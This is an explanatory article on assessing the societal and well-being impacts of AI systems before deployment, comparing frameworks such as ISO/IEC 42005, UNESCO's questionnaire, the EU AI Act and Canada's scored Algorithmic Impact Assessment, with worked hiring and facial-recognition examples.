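# Assessing the societal and well-being impacts of AI systems before deployment

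## What is an impact assessment of an AI system?

An impact assessment of an AI system is a documented process in which an organisation identifies the effects the system is likely to have on people and society, judges how much they matter, and decides what to do about them. These effects can include discrimination, loss of privacy, loneliness, lost work and environmental damage. Some laws require such assessments, and several standards bodies recommend them, for the companies that build AI and the employers and public agencies that use it. Most assessors do this before a system goes into use, though some do it afterwards to find out what went wrong.

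*Assembling Accountability* (2021), a comparison of impact assessments in five older fields by the New York research institute Data & Society, also includes assigning responsibility for the effects in the definition. It separates impacts from harms. For example, if a hiring algorithm makes more errors about women than about men, the gap in error rates is the impact, and the harm is that a woman unfairly misses out on the job. Assessors measure the gap because they can, and hope that it reflects the harm, but sometimes it does so poorly. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) point out that environmental assessors estimate the pollutants in a river but do not measure the illness and inedible crops that people suffer. They see a distinct risk that AI assessments will likewise use metrics that make sense to the organisation but are far removed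 from anyone's experience.

An impact is also the difference between what happens if a project goes ahead and what happens under a baseline, usually one in which there is no project or an alternative replaces it. When the city council of Menlo Park, California, had to decide on a large development in 2016, its consultants estimated the city's costs and revenues with and without the development. They included everything residents cared about, from schools to safe streets, as an effect on the city's budget. For a hiring tool, the natural baseline is the employer's current process, which usually relies on recruiters who read CVs and have their own biases. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so the exercise is, in the words of Metcalf and colleagues, "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor".

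### Risk assessments, audits and model evaluations

Suppose an employer is considering buying software that scores job applicants from their CVs and cover letters. Several kinds of checks are available for such software, and people often confuse their names.

In an impact assessment of recruitment software, an employer examines how the software would affect applicants and people who might otherwise have applied. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), a UK government guide for employers, illustrates this with invented cases. In one, an employer wants a tool that writes job descriptions. It consults potential applicants, who warn that non-inclusive wording could keep qualified people from applying, so it has a trained employee review every description before the advert goes live.

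A risk assessment is broader than an impact assessment because it also covers risks to the organisation. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) lists reputational risk alongside bias and privacy. For the CV software, the employer's list might include a lawsuit or a supplier that goes bankrupt, neither of which is an effect on an applicant. The two overlap, and an employer can do one as part of the other. techUK, a trade association, distinguishes them differently, saying that impact assessments identify foreseeable effects and risk assessments set strategies for mitigation. That is hard to reconcile with practice, since the employer in the job-description case ends its impact assessment with a mitigation. It is better to distinguish the two by whose losses they cover.

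An audit checks a system against a criterion. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) traces one common type, the bias audit, to field experiments in which social scientists sent employers identical applications under different names and compared the replies. An auditor of the CV software similarly varies its inputs and compares its outputs. Because the method tests a concrete hypothesis, software that shows no gender bias may still discriminate in some other way. The UK recruitment guide gives a hypothetical example involving similar software. Because the audit covers disability as well as sex, ethnicity and age, it can show that disabled and neurodivergent applicants may lose out. The employer buys the tool but sends applicants who declare a disability to a human reviewer.

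"Audit" is the most loosely used of these words. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, it has no settled meaning for AI, and in a law it may mean anything from a company's self-assessment to a rigorous review by independent outsiders.

A model evaluation tests a model's behaviour by giving it inputs and scoring its outputs. In another of the guide's invented cases, a supplier advertises an interview transcription tool as 97% accurate for native English speakers. On a sample that includes non-native speakers, it is 95% accurate, still above the 90% that the buyer expects of a human transcriber. Such a test is useful, but it can reveal only errors, and a system can also do harm without making any. Data & Society illustrates this with facial recognition, which can cause a wrongful arrest when it makes an error and can scare people away from a protest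 when it works perfectly.

Evaluations and audits serve as evidence within an impact assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) describes audits as outside scrutiny that can form part of a wider assessment.

### Who knows what

An AI model is the trained component, here the software that turns a CV into a number. An AI system is that model placed in a product with a purpose and users. It includes the cut-off score, the screen that shows recruiters the ranking, and the process for sending some applicants to a human. The same model can be used carefully or recklessly, depending on the system.

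The developer of an AI model or system is the organisation that builds it (called the "provider" in EU law), and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A developer knows what data the model was trained on, how it performed in tests, and where it is weak. It may share some of this in a model card, a standardised summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits. A deployer, such as an employer using a system to score job applicants, knows who applies for its jobs, what the work involves, and whether recruiters treat a score as advice or as a final decision.

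In a hypothetical case in the UK guide, an employer pilots a ranking algorithm, and it performs 20% below the results that the supplier showed before the sale. The supplier suspects that the employer's data labels are leading the model to wrong conclusions. Together they change how the employer categorises its data, and performance recovers. Neither could have found the problem alone, because the supplier could not see the labels from its own offices and the employer could not diagnose the model. The case does not show how often pilots go wrong, but it helps explain why the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology tells employers to assess the system they want before buying it, and then to assess the system they receive before using it.

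The gap between what a developer knows and what its customers know is wider for a general-purpose model, the kind behind today's chatbots. The developer cannot fully know whether a customer will use the model to rank CVs, draft adverts or keep lonely people company. An employer that builds a hiring tool on it may know very little about how it was trained.

Companies that start projects and agencies that review them often both lack some of the expertise an assessment needs, and in many fields consultants supply it. Metcalf and colleagues observe, for example, that assessors need a chemist, a clinician and a developmental psychologist to connect a toxin in groundwater to a child's trouble at school. Applicants also have relevant knowledge, such as which question on a form makes a disabled person give up, but they can contribute it only if they know that the system exists.

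### Where the practice comes from

Impact assessment began in environmental policy. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the human environment before going ahead. Lawsuits, later legislation and scholarship expanded the list of effects, and a single impact statement may now cover chemical pollution, archaeological sites, traffic, human health and how fairly past damage was distributed among communities. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, credit the procedure with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and the public better informed, although it has not stopped environmental decline.

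Impact assessments were next applied to privacy. A 2002 US law requires federal agencies to assess systems that handle personal information and to publish the results. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, extended a similar duty to private companies. They must carry out a data protection impact assessment when their use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and consult the regulator if they cannot reduce that risk.

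Human rights impact assessments developed mostly as a voluntary practice rather than a legal requirement. Companies commission them to learn how a mine, a plantation or a supply chain affects the people around it, and the practice spread after the United Nations endorsed its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. In one early case, the consultancy On Common Ground examined the Marlin mine in Guatemala after production had been running for years. The assessors had no baseline to compare the changes with, so they dropped the word "impact" and called their report a human rights assessment.

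Types of impact assessment differ considerably in who judges the results. A developer that wants to build a pipeline in the United States answers to a separate agency that can demand changes, while a company that commissions a human rights assessment decides for itself which findings to act on.

Reisman and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, proposed impact assessments for public agencies' use of AI in April 2018. Before committing to an automated decision system, an agency would publish its definition of such systems, disclose each system's purpose and reach, assess it for inaccuracy, bias and harm, and plan how outside researchers could examine it once in use. The public would then comment, and people could challenge an assessment they thought inadequate. Data protection assessments differ because companies need not publish them and outside researchers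 have no built-in role. The proposal also covers systems that an agency does not buy. For example, the data company Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council.

According to *Examining the Black Box*, Canada's government took up AI Now's recommendation. The government's 2019 directive requires federal agencies to assess their automated decision systems. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes the Canadian assessment as a checklist. In 2020 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published IEEE 7010, a standard for tracking how a system affects people's well-being. On 28 May 2025 (IEC, 2025), ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 42005, a 39-page guide to AI impact assessment for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI.

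### The timing problem

All these procedures face a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". The employer with the CV software faces a small version of this Collingridge dilemma. Before signing, it can easily turn the tool down, but it hasn't seen how the tool works on its own applicants. Two years later it has that evidence, but it may also have dropped its old process and trained its recruiters to use the scores.

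An assessment before deployment tries to identify some of an AI system's effects earlier. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* finds that most governments also concentrate on predicting harm. Collingridge himself spent much of his effort on ways to keep technology controllable. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and making decisions that people can later correct. If he was right, a good assessment of the CV software would forecast its effects and also examine how hard it would be to stop using it. A short contract and a working manual alternative might protect applicants better than a more elaborate forecast.

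Software can be assessed "before deployment" at several points, unlike a dam, which has more or less one. A developer can assess a model before releasing it, an agency before signing a contract, and an employer before using it on the first real applicant. The product also changes after deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2020 that live systems are updated frequently, while most bias audits happen only once or twice. The supplier in the UK guide's audit case promises a new audit every six months. If its software changed every three weeks, it would go through about eight versions between audits. Performance can also decline when the software stays the same, because applicants and jobs change.

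ISO (2025) recommends assessing a system throughout its life, from design to monitoring after release. *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, by the law firm CMS, lists events that should prompt a reassessment, including changes in the system's intended use, its users, its operating environment or the law. For a product that is constantly updated, "before deployment" can reasonably mean a full assessment before first use and a shorter one before any change that could alter who gains and who loses. The developer is best placed to decide which updates need the shorter assessment, and an employer can reassess only after the updates it hears about.

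### Voluntary standards, harmonised standards and binding rules

A voluntary standard, such as ISO/IEC 42005, is a published procedure or set of requirements that no law obliges anyone to follow. The IEC describes ISO/IEC 42005 as guidance, and CMS notes that it does not require certification, so CMS's wording is too strong when it writes of what organisations "must" do under it. A customer can still make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract.

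A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission requests to support a law. A company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. The company can prove compliance another way, but it then has to make the case itself. Following an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42005 does not by itself create this presumption.

A binding rule is one that an organisation risks legal consequences for breaking. It may apply only to some organisations. Canada's directive covers federal agencies but not private employers, whereas the EU's data protection law covers both public bodies and private employers.

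Whether the law requires an impact assessment is separate from whether anyone outside the organisation judges it. Data & Society uses the sociologist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A company's voluntary commitments may be useful, but they do not meet this definition because the company is its own forum. A legal duty does not always provide an outside forum either. US law requires federal agencies to assess the privacy impacts of their systems, but each agency vouches for the adequacy of its own assessment.

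## Which impacts are organisations asked to assess?

The impacts an employer looks for when it assesses its hiring software depend largely on whose list it uses. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) needed such a list to study how developers test their models, but they found no taxonomy of social impacts that the field widely accepts.

*A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) examined the contents of 38 documents that gave practical instructions for assessing AI, selected from 181 available by September 2021. Universities wrote 16 of the 38, public bodies nine, companies and civil society groups five each, and standards and professional bodies three. Human rights came up most often, and the review cites 21 of the documents for it. Bias, fairness and the misuse of personal data were also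 common. Only three documents dealt with the environment, two with jobs and one with democracy. Only one document distinguished short-term from long-term risks.

Legal duties probably explain part of this pattern. About half of the documents referred to such duties, most often those under the EU's data protection regulation, and an organisation that already has lawyers and forms for privacy will find it easy to include in an assessment. The counts show only whether a document mentions a topic, so a passing reference in a blog post counts the same as a full procedure in a handbook.

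The 38 assessment methods that Stahl and colleagues reviewed are also old. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* names newer instruments from the United States, the EU, Brazil, Microsoft and Meta, but it still relies on their review of assessment methods. Attention to the environment, at least, seems to have grown since 2021, because most of the main lists now have a heading for it.

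### The main lists compared

The "benefits and harms" clause of ISO/IEC 42005 covers eight topics, listed in the contents of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), an identical national edition. An annex provides a template for sorting harms and benefits by objective. According to CMS's summary of the ISO standard, the annex covers largely the same topics and adds security.

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a questionnaire mainly for officials who buy AI systems. It follows the principles of a recommendation that UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in 2021. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) presents a research taxonomy for models that generate text, images, audio or video, developed from workshops with thirty experts. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*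 is a scored questionnaire that places an automated decision system in one of four impact levels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises what certain deployers must describe before first use under Article 27 of the EU AI Act.

| Instrument | Topics listed | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Accountability; transparency; fairness and discrimination; privacy; reliability; safety; explainability; environmental impact | Alongside harms |
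| UNESCO | Safety and security; fairness, non-discrimination and diversity; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight; transparency and accountability; awareness and literacy | A separate table under each principle |
| Solaiman and colleagues, model level | Bias and stereotypes; cultural values and sensitive content; unequal performance; environmental cost; privacy; financial cost; data and moderation labour | Focus on harms |
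| Solaiman and colleagues, society level | Trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; ecosystem and environment | Focus on harms |
| Government of Canada | Rights; health or well-being; economic interests; sustainability of an ecosystem | No heading |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Purpose; scope; people affected; specific risks; oversight; arrangements if the risks materialise | No heading |

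The EU's headings don't specify particular harms, so assessors have to identify them, usually by drawing on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. MediaLaws (2025) published questions to guide them through this one right at a time. For human dignity, for example, the assessor asks whether a system weakens people's control over their life choices or risks treating them as mere data points. *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), from the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, takes a similar approach. Officials first discuss why they want an algorithm, what goes into it and how they will use it, then consider rights in the fourth and last part.

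Half of ISO's topics (accountability, transparency, reliability and explainability) describe the system and its owner, whereas Canada's four describe things that people or ecosystems can lose. A benefits office could explain every refusal clearly and log every decision, yet still leave a family unable to pay its rent. An assessor who uses ISO's headings therefore needs to ask how each of these properties helps people.

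Lists can differ within one country too. The Ontario Human Rights Commission built its assessment around discrimination and human rights obligations, so it might not cover a threat to a wetland or to a town's main source of income. Both would fall under the federal government's headings.

### Testing a model and studying a society

The taxonomy by Solaiman and colleagues has seven categories for what an assessor can find out about a model before anyone has chosen a use for it.

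For bias, testers look for harmful associations, such as a model repeatedly portraying nurses as women and surgeons as men. Sensitive content includes hate speech and violent or sexual material. There is no universal standard for assessing it, and the automated scorers that many testers use are themselves biased. They flag harmless words for identities as toxic and miss coded insults. Unequal performance is a separate category from bias, because a model can avoid stereotyping Swahili speakers and still answer worse in Swahili. Testers check for it by running the same evaluation for each language, dialect or group and reporting the results separately, since an average would hide the gap.

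Environmental cost covers energy use and carbon emissions, although researchers disagree about how much of the supply chain to count. To assess privacy, testers check whether a model repeats phone numbers, addresses or medical records from its training data. Financial cost affects society because it determines who can afford to build or use a model. Developers often charge by the token, a fragment of text. A model may split text in a language it has rarely seen into more tokens, so speakers of that language pay more for the same message. The last category, data and moderation labour, concerns how much the people who label training data and screen violent content are paid, and whether they get psychological support.

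The description "testable on the model alone" fits these impacts only loosely. For example, querying a chatbot won't reveal what a moderator earned. To assess labour, financial cost and much of the environmental cost, outsiders depend on the developer's records, and Reuel and colleagues point out that only developers can report on these matters authoritatively.

At the level of people and society, impacts in the five categories depend on who uses the model and how. Trust and autonomy includes faith in the news and overreliance on a model's answers. Inequality includes abuse and the erasure of communities. Concentration of authority covers surveillance, weapons and the spread of one culture's norms through a product sold worldwide. The fourth category covers jobs and creative work, and the fifth covers environmental effects and the gap between those who have resources and those who don't.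 Methods for assessing these impacts are much less developed. Solaiman and colleagues suggest repeated surveys for trust and, for surveillance, counting how many systems or devices are in use, which they call "a brute force measure".

Biased outputs and systemic discrimination need different evidence. Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise loan applications for its staff. A tester submits the same application under two surnames and finds that the summary is warmer for one of them. The tester could establish this bias in an afternoon with a few hundred such pairs and no real borrowers. That would not establish systemic discrimination, because loan officers might ignore the summaries, or the bank might be one of twenty in town. To show that a group is losing access to credit, a researcher would need data on approvals, interest rates and defaults by group, across lenders and over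 several years, and some idea of what lending looked like before the model was introduced.

The model could also pass the test and still do harm. Suppose the bank approves 50 of 100 applicants from a rich district and 50 of 100 from a poor one, so the approval rates are equal. If 5 of the rich borrowers and 15 of the poor ones default, three times as many people in the poor district end up with a ruined credit record, and fewer people there will qualify next year. Solaiman and colleagues cite research on lending that found this kind of disconnect between meeting a fairness target at one moment and the effects over time. Testing a model before release can support claims about its outputs and suggest where to look for discrimination, but the wider claim about its effects on people can't be supported until there is evidence of what happens to them.

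### Where the lists agree and conflict

Nearly all the lists include discrimination and privacy in some form, and most include the environment. Fewer lists include other impacts. Canada has a heading for health or well-being, while ISO's closest topic is safety. ISO mentions "unwanted reductions in workforce" as a concern in its introduction, but none of its eight topics is work. Only Solaiman and colleagues have a separate category for the labour behind a model.

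Doing well under one heading can also mean doing worse under another. UNESCO gives the example of transparency, which can expose personal data. Filters that remove hateful content can make a model worse for the communities they are supposed to protect, because they also remove those communities' slang and reclaimed insults. Testers need data on people's ethnicity or disability to measure unequal performance, but privacy law may restrict that data. More training data in a minority language would improve performance for its speakers, but some Indigenous groups have resisted this use of their language and culture.

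According to CMS, ISO's guide tells organisations to document how such objectives interact. This is sensible, but it leaves each organisation to choose between the objectives.

### What the lists tend to leave out

Assessment frameworks differ in how they treat benefits. Stahl and colleagues found that most of the documents they reviewed open with the good that AI can do and present assessment as a way to keep it while managing the downsides. These documents assume that AI in general is beneficial, so the assessor may never have to show that a particular system is. Solaiman and colleagues instead define social impact with a focus on harm. Neither approach helps an official decide whether a translation service that makes mistakes is better than a hospital having no interpreter at night. UNESCO's separate tables for positive outcomes are better here, because the official has to state how large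 each benefit is, who gets it and how likely it is. UNESCO also asks whether the buyer considered an option without AI. ISO/IEC's technical report on beneficial AI systems, *Information technology* (2025), covers how to measure a system's value and how that value differs between stakeholders.

People who never use a system are easy to miss because they are not customers and rarely complain to the right company. They include moderators who watch violent videos, singers whose voices are cloned and households beside data centres. *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues that risk frameworks have mostly taken the perspective of those who sell and adopt AI, and have neglected those who experience the harm. Some instruments do consider people who are not users. BSI's *Framework published to assess ethical and operational impact of AI* (2025), an announcement by the UK's national standards body, describes ISO/IEC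 42005 as covering indirect as well as direct effects, and UNESCO asks who has the least power to influence the system. But an assessment can consider these people without giving them much say in it. The Dutch ministry's handbook involves the project leader and legal adviser in all four parts of its assessment and a citizen panel in only one.

Slow effects get less attention than sudden ones. A gradual loss of trust in the news, unlike a wrongful arrest, has no specific date or victim. UNESCO asks assessors to mark each impact as short-term, medium-term, long-term or intergenerational. This makes them consider later effects, but marking an impact "long-term" does not describe how it will build up.

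The hardest gap to close is the combined effect of many systems, because the instruments mostly assess one system or model at a time. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly marks down applicants who spent years caring for a relative. If one employer uses it, such an applicant loses one job. If fifty employers in her city license it, she stays out of work, even though each employer can truthfully report a small effect on a few candidates. Answers to UNESCO's questions about dependence on outside models would show that the employers share a component, but no single employer can see how often the others reject her. The developer or a regulator is better placed to add up the cases.

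### Rights against well-being

An assessor with a complete list of impacts still has to choose how to judge them. One approach is based on rights, and holds that some things must not be done to a person even if others would benefit. The other is based on well-being, and adds up everyone's gains and losses to find the option with the best total. The EU's assessment takes the first approach, while IEEE 7010, which covers domains such as health, community and work, takes the second. BSI's announcement puts "rights, dignity, and well-being" together at the core of ISO/IEC 42005, as if they never conflicted. Usually they don't, since a system that discriminates also tends to make people miserable.

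They can differ, as in this example with invented figures. A city of one million people is considering live facial recognition on every public camera. Its analysts measure the effects in points. One point is a one-step increase in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year.

The cameras prevent 300 assaults a year. Each victim would have lost 2 points, so this is a gain of 600. Another 400,000 residents feel slightly safer and gain 0.01 points each, which adds 4,000. However, 100,000 residents dislike being watched and lose 0.02 points each, for a loss of 2,000. Police stop 50 people by mistake, who lose 2 points each, or 100 in total. And 10,000 people stay away from demonstrations and lose 0.1 points each, or 1,000 in total. The gains come to 4,600 and the losses to 3,100, so the city is 1,500 points better off and should install the system.

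An official using UNESCO's assessment would reach the opposite verdict much sooner. UNESCO's recommendation rules out AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, and the official must establish that a project is not prohibited before going on to the tables of benefits. The official would therefore reach a verdict without considering the 300 assaults, and would do the same if there were 3,000.

Defenders of rights can point out that most of the gain comes from a tiny improvement in how safe a large number of people feel. Even if each person whom the police wrongly stopped lost all 10 points for the year, the cameras would still produce a net gain of 1,100. Harm to a few people barely changes a total of this kind, and they are often the same few each time. The result also depends on a number that nobody can measure before the cameras are on. If the unease of those who dislike being watched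 is 0.04 points instead of 0.02, the gain becomes a loss of 500. The city, which wants the system, would estimate that number. Solaiman and colleagues similarly warn that evaluations cannot justify uses that violate rights.

The case for assessing well-being starts with the 300 people, who are as real as those the police stop by mistake. The difficulty of counting their injuries is not a good enough reason to leave them out. Victims of assault also have rights, so appealing to rights does not entirely avoid comparing the two groups. A rights checklist can also miss harms. For example, an adult might freely choose a companion chatbot that handles data lawfully and treats everyone alike, and be lonelier after a year. It is hard to say which right the company violated, but a well-being assessment would include the increase in loneliness.

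Some of the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because most rights are not absolute. UNESCO accepts limits on them that are lawful, necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Judging proportionality means asking how much good the aim does, so benefits still count, although under stricter conditions than in a simple sum of benefits and harms. For example, a plan to search one day's station footage for a missing child would probably not fall under the ban on mass surveillance, but the city would still have to show that no less intrusive method would work. The firm disagreement is about which uses should be banned outright, whatever their forecast impacts.

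Organisations have another reason to prefer impacts they can quantify. techUK's *Why consider AI system impact assessments* says that profit-minded organisations often misunderstand and fear human rights, which can seem long-term and hard to quantify. Stahl and colleagues note that rights can be expressed as costs and benefits, but that an organisation may count only its own. A company that lists a rights violation as a possible fine is assessing neither rights nor overall costs and benefits, because it leaves out the person whose right was violated. If the fine is unlikely, the assessment will give the violation almost no weight.

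## How is an impact assessment carried out, step by step?

ISO/IEC 42005 sets out the most general procedure. Its final draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), has one clause on the process and another on what the written assessment should contain. Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire instead. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, recommends judging each possible harm on four qualities and has no fixed formula for combining them.

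### The ISO/IEC procedure

The employer in our earlier example, which is considering software to score CVs, receives 4,000 applications a year. (All figures in this example are invented.) It starts by writing down how it will carry out the assessment and how the assessment will fit with checks it already makes. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, explains in its guide to the standard that coordinating these checks avoids duplicated work. For example, the employer's privacy assessment may already list the personal data that the software uses. The team can reuse this list but not the privacy assessment's conclusion, because software that uses data lawfully can still deny interviews to people who should get them.

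The employer then decides when to assess the software and which later events should trigger a new assessment. Because of the Collingridge dilemma, it plans a short assessment before signing the contract and a full one after a pilot. It also plans to reassess the software if the model is updated to a new version or the software is used for a different type of job. In a poor assessment, the work starts only after the contract is signed, or the only trigger is "significant change" and nobody is responsible for noticing one.

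To set the scope, the team describes the software, its purpose, and its intended and unintended uses. It also records where the software will run, in which languages, and whom it will affect. The main choice is whether to assess only the score or the whole hiring process around it. The score alone is easier to test, but a narrow scope misses how recruiters respond to it, and they may never open a CV with a low score. A weak scope statement tends to resemble the supplier's marketing material. It might list recruiters as users but omit applicants, or leave out that some applicants write their CVs in Welsh.

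Next, the employer names the people who will carry out the assessment, review it and put any remedies in place. ISACA recommends a mix of technical, legal and compliance expertise. The hiring manager knows the most about the jobs, but she also wants the software, so the employer asks her for the facts and has someone from another department judge them. If one person holds every role, nobody is likely to object to the plan. A remedy assigned to "the AI team" rather than a named person may not get done.

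The employer sets thresholds for sensitive uses, restricted uses and the scale of impacts before it sees any results. Organisations generally call a use sensitive if it needs closer review, and restricted if they forbid it or allow it only on certain conditions. This employer treats any score that can lead to a rejection as sensitive, and it forbids guessing an applicant's personality from a photo. It counts an effect as serious if the software widens the gap in shortlisting rates between two groups by more than 5 percentage points. A threshold of 3 or 8 points would also have been defensible, but if the employer chose the number after the pilot, a reader should suspect that it picked one the software could pass.

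The team then performs the assessment by collecting evidence on the data, the model, the place of use, and the likely benefits and harms, including harms from failures and misuse. ISO/IEC's earlier draft called this part "Actual and potential impacts", and the final draft calls it "Actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts". Under the new wording, the team doesn't have to list every conceivable effect, but it must still decide which effects it could reasonably foresee.

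In the pilot, the employer runs the software on 400 old applications that recruiters have already sorted. Eighty came from people who had taken a career break of more than a year. The recruiters shortlisted 20 of those 80 (25%) and 96 of the other 320 (30%). The software also picks 96 of the 320, but only 12 of the 80 (15%). A team that did not think to check career breaks separately would see only that the shortlist had shrunk from 116 people to 108.

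To analyse the results, the employer compares them with the thresholds. The gap between the two groups has grown from 5 points to 15, which is twice the increase that the employer considers serious. If 800 of its 4,000 yearly applicants have had a career break, about 80 of them would lose an interview each year because of the software. A difference of eight people in a pilot could partly be luck, so the employer should test several hundred more CVs with career breaks before it relies on that estimate. It can then ask the supplier for a fix, limit how it uses the scores, or not buy the software. The analysis is poor if it quantifies the benefits, such as 600 hours of recruiters' time saved, but not the harms.

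The team records its evidence, its reasoning and the options it rejected. The record needs enough detail for a new employee to work out why the company went ahead. ISACA recommends making it accessible to the relevant people inside and outside the organisation, so the employer has to choose what applicants may see. It could publish the shortlisting rates and keep the supplier's technical details confidential. BSI notes that the standard includes a template, which helps a team cover every topic, although a team can complete it without making any decisions. BSI also describes the standard as a companion to ISO/IEC 42001, under which companies can obtain certification.

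Approval is useful only if the approver can refuse, so an approval dated after the launch was probably a formality. The employer must decide how senior the approver should be and whether someone who promised the board savings from the software can judge it fairly. Here the finance director made that promise, so the head of human resources decides instead, and approves the software on condition that a recruiter reads every CV with a career break, whatever its score.

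For monitoring, the employer compares shortlisting rates every three months and sets a gap at which it will stop using the scores. If it tracked only speed and errors, it would miss the problem the pilot found. It also has to check what recruiters do with the extra CVs, because they might read each one and still follow the score.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

The employer in this example chose its own thresholds, and one more eager to buy the system could have chosen looser ones. Canada's federal government sets thresholds centrally for its departments. Under its current rules, a department that wants to automate all or part of an administrative decision answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about the measures it takes to manage that risk. Each answer earns points.

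| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total for risk | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| Total for mitigation | 41 | 77 |

The risk points add up to a raw impact score. The department deducts 15% from this score only if it has at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77). The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: level I (little to no impact) up to 25%, level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and level IV (very high) from 76%.

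Suppose a system has a raw score of 93, or 55%. With 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 93 × 0.85 = 79.05, or 46.8%, and the system moves from level III to level II. With 61 points, or 79%, it gets no reduction and stays at level III, just as it would with no mitigation points.

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* reports the scores for an AI assistant that helps staff resolve a backlog of errors in civil servants' pay. The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, for which the Government of Canada gives maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. The assistant had 54 risk points and 37 mitigation points. Since 37 is 80.4% of 46, it just qualified for the deduction, and its risk score fell to 46, or 37% of the maximum. With one fewer mitigation point, it would have stayed at 54, or 43%. Both scores are level II, so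 the deduction did not change the assistant's impact level.

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it checks that the answers fit the system it has built. It publishes the final results and reviews them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Only a new assessment can lower the system's level; carrying out the measures required at that level does not.

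The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out the duties for each level. The table lists the main ones as they stood before the government amended the directive in June 2025.

| Level | Expert review | Final decision | Explanation | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | The system may decide alone | A general one, published | None |
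| II | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | An individual one after a refusal | None |
| III | At least one expert | A human must decide | An individual one after a refusal | Deputy head (the department's top official) |
| IV | At least two experts | A human must decide | An individual one after a refusal | Treasury Board (a committee of ministers) |

According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the 2025 amendments strengthened senior officials' accountability and the rules on transparency, testing and monitoring. The government's November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve systems at levels I and II, and that the public receive a notice at every level. The draft kept the rule that a human makes the final decision at levels III and IV. If that rule still stands,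 the single mitigation point in the 55% example determines whether a person must make the final decision on a claim.

### Problems with the score

The total score is a very poor measure of harm, but it is a reasonable way to sort hundreds of projects. Departments that give the same answers get the same level, and a department cannot lighten its own duties without changing an answer it has to publish.

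The risk score adds up things that have no common unit. In the pay assessment, taking data from a device connected to the internet or a phone line added 4 points, while a moderate impact on people's health and well-being added 2. The department expected its staff to benefit from less repetitive work and less stress, but this impact still raised the risk score because the question was about its size, not its direction.

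A system can also score high on impact and still get a low level because it scores low on technology. Under the current maximums, a system with the worst possible answers about its impacts, the decision and the project would have 52 + 8 + 22 = 82 points. If it scored zero in the other three parts, its total would be 49%, or level II, and under the rules in the table it could decide cases alone. This is an extreme case, since no real system is likely to score zero on data. But the data questions carry more points in total than the impact questions, so a department that uses simple software and tidy records to cut off people's income could get a lower level as a result.

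Scores from different assessments are also not always comparable. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a score of 27 and level II to a tool that prioritises recalculations of employment insurance. The government placed another employment insurance tool at level I even though it scored 30, probably because the two assessments used versions of the questionnaire with different maximum scores. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes how the government has revised the scoring over time. A reader who compares two published scores without checking the versions could easily misjudge which tool was rated as having the higher impact.

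The most serious weakness is that the department answers questions about its own project. When it does not know an answer, the instructions tell it to choose the lowest-scoring option. A system that would score 96 points (57%) if the department knew every answer would score only 84 (50%) if it did not know three answers worth 4 points each, and would move from level III to level II. Missing knowledge should raise the level, since a department that cannot say where its data came from has more reason to be careful.

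Judgements can also be generous. In the pay assessment, the department expected "little to no impact" on people's economic interests, although the assistant is meant to help correct their pay. One reason was that the prototype used synthetic (artificial) data. That reason was fair for the prototype but no longer held once the department began testing with real data in August 2024.

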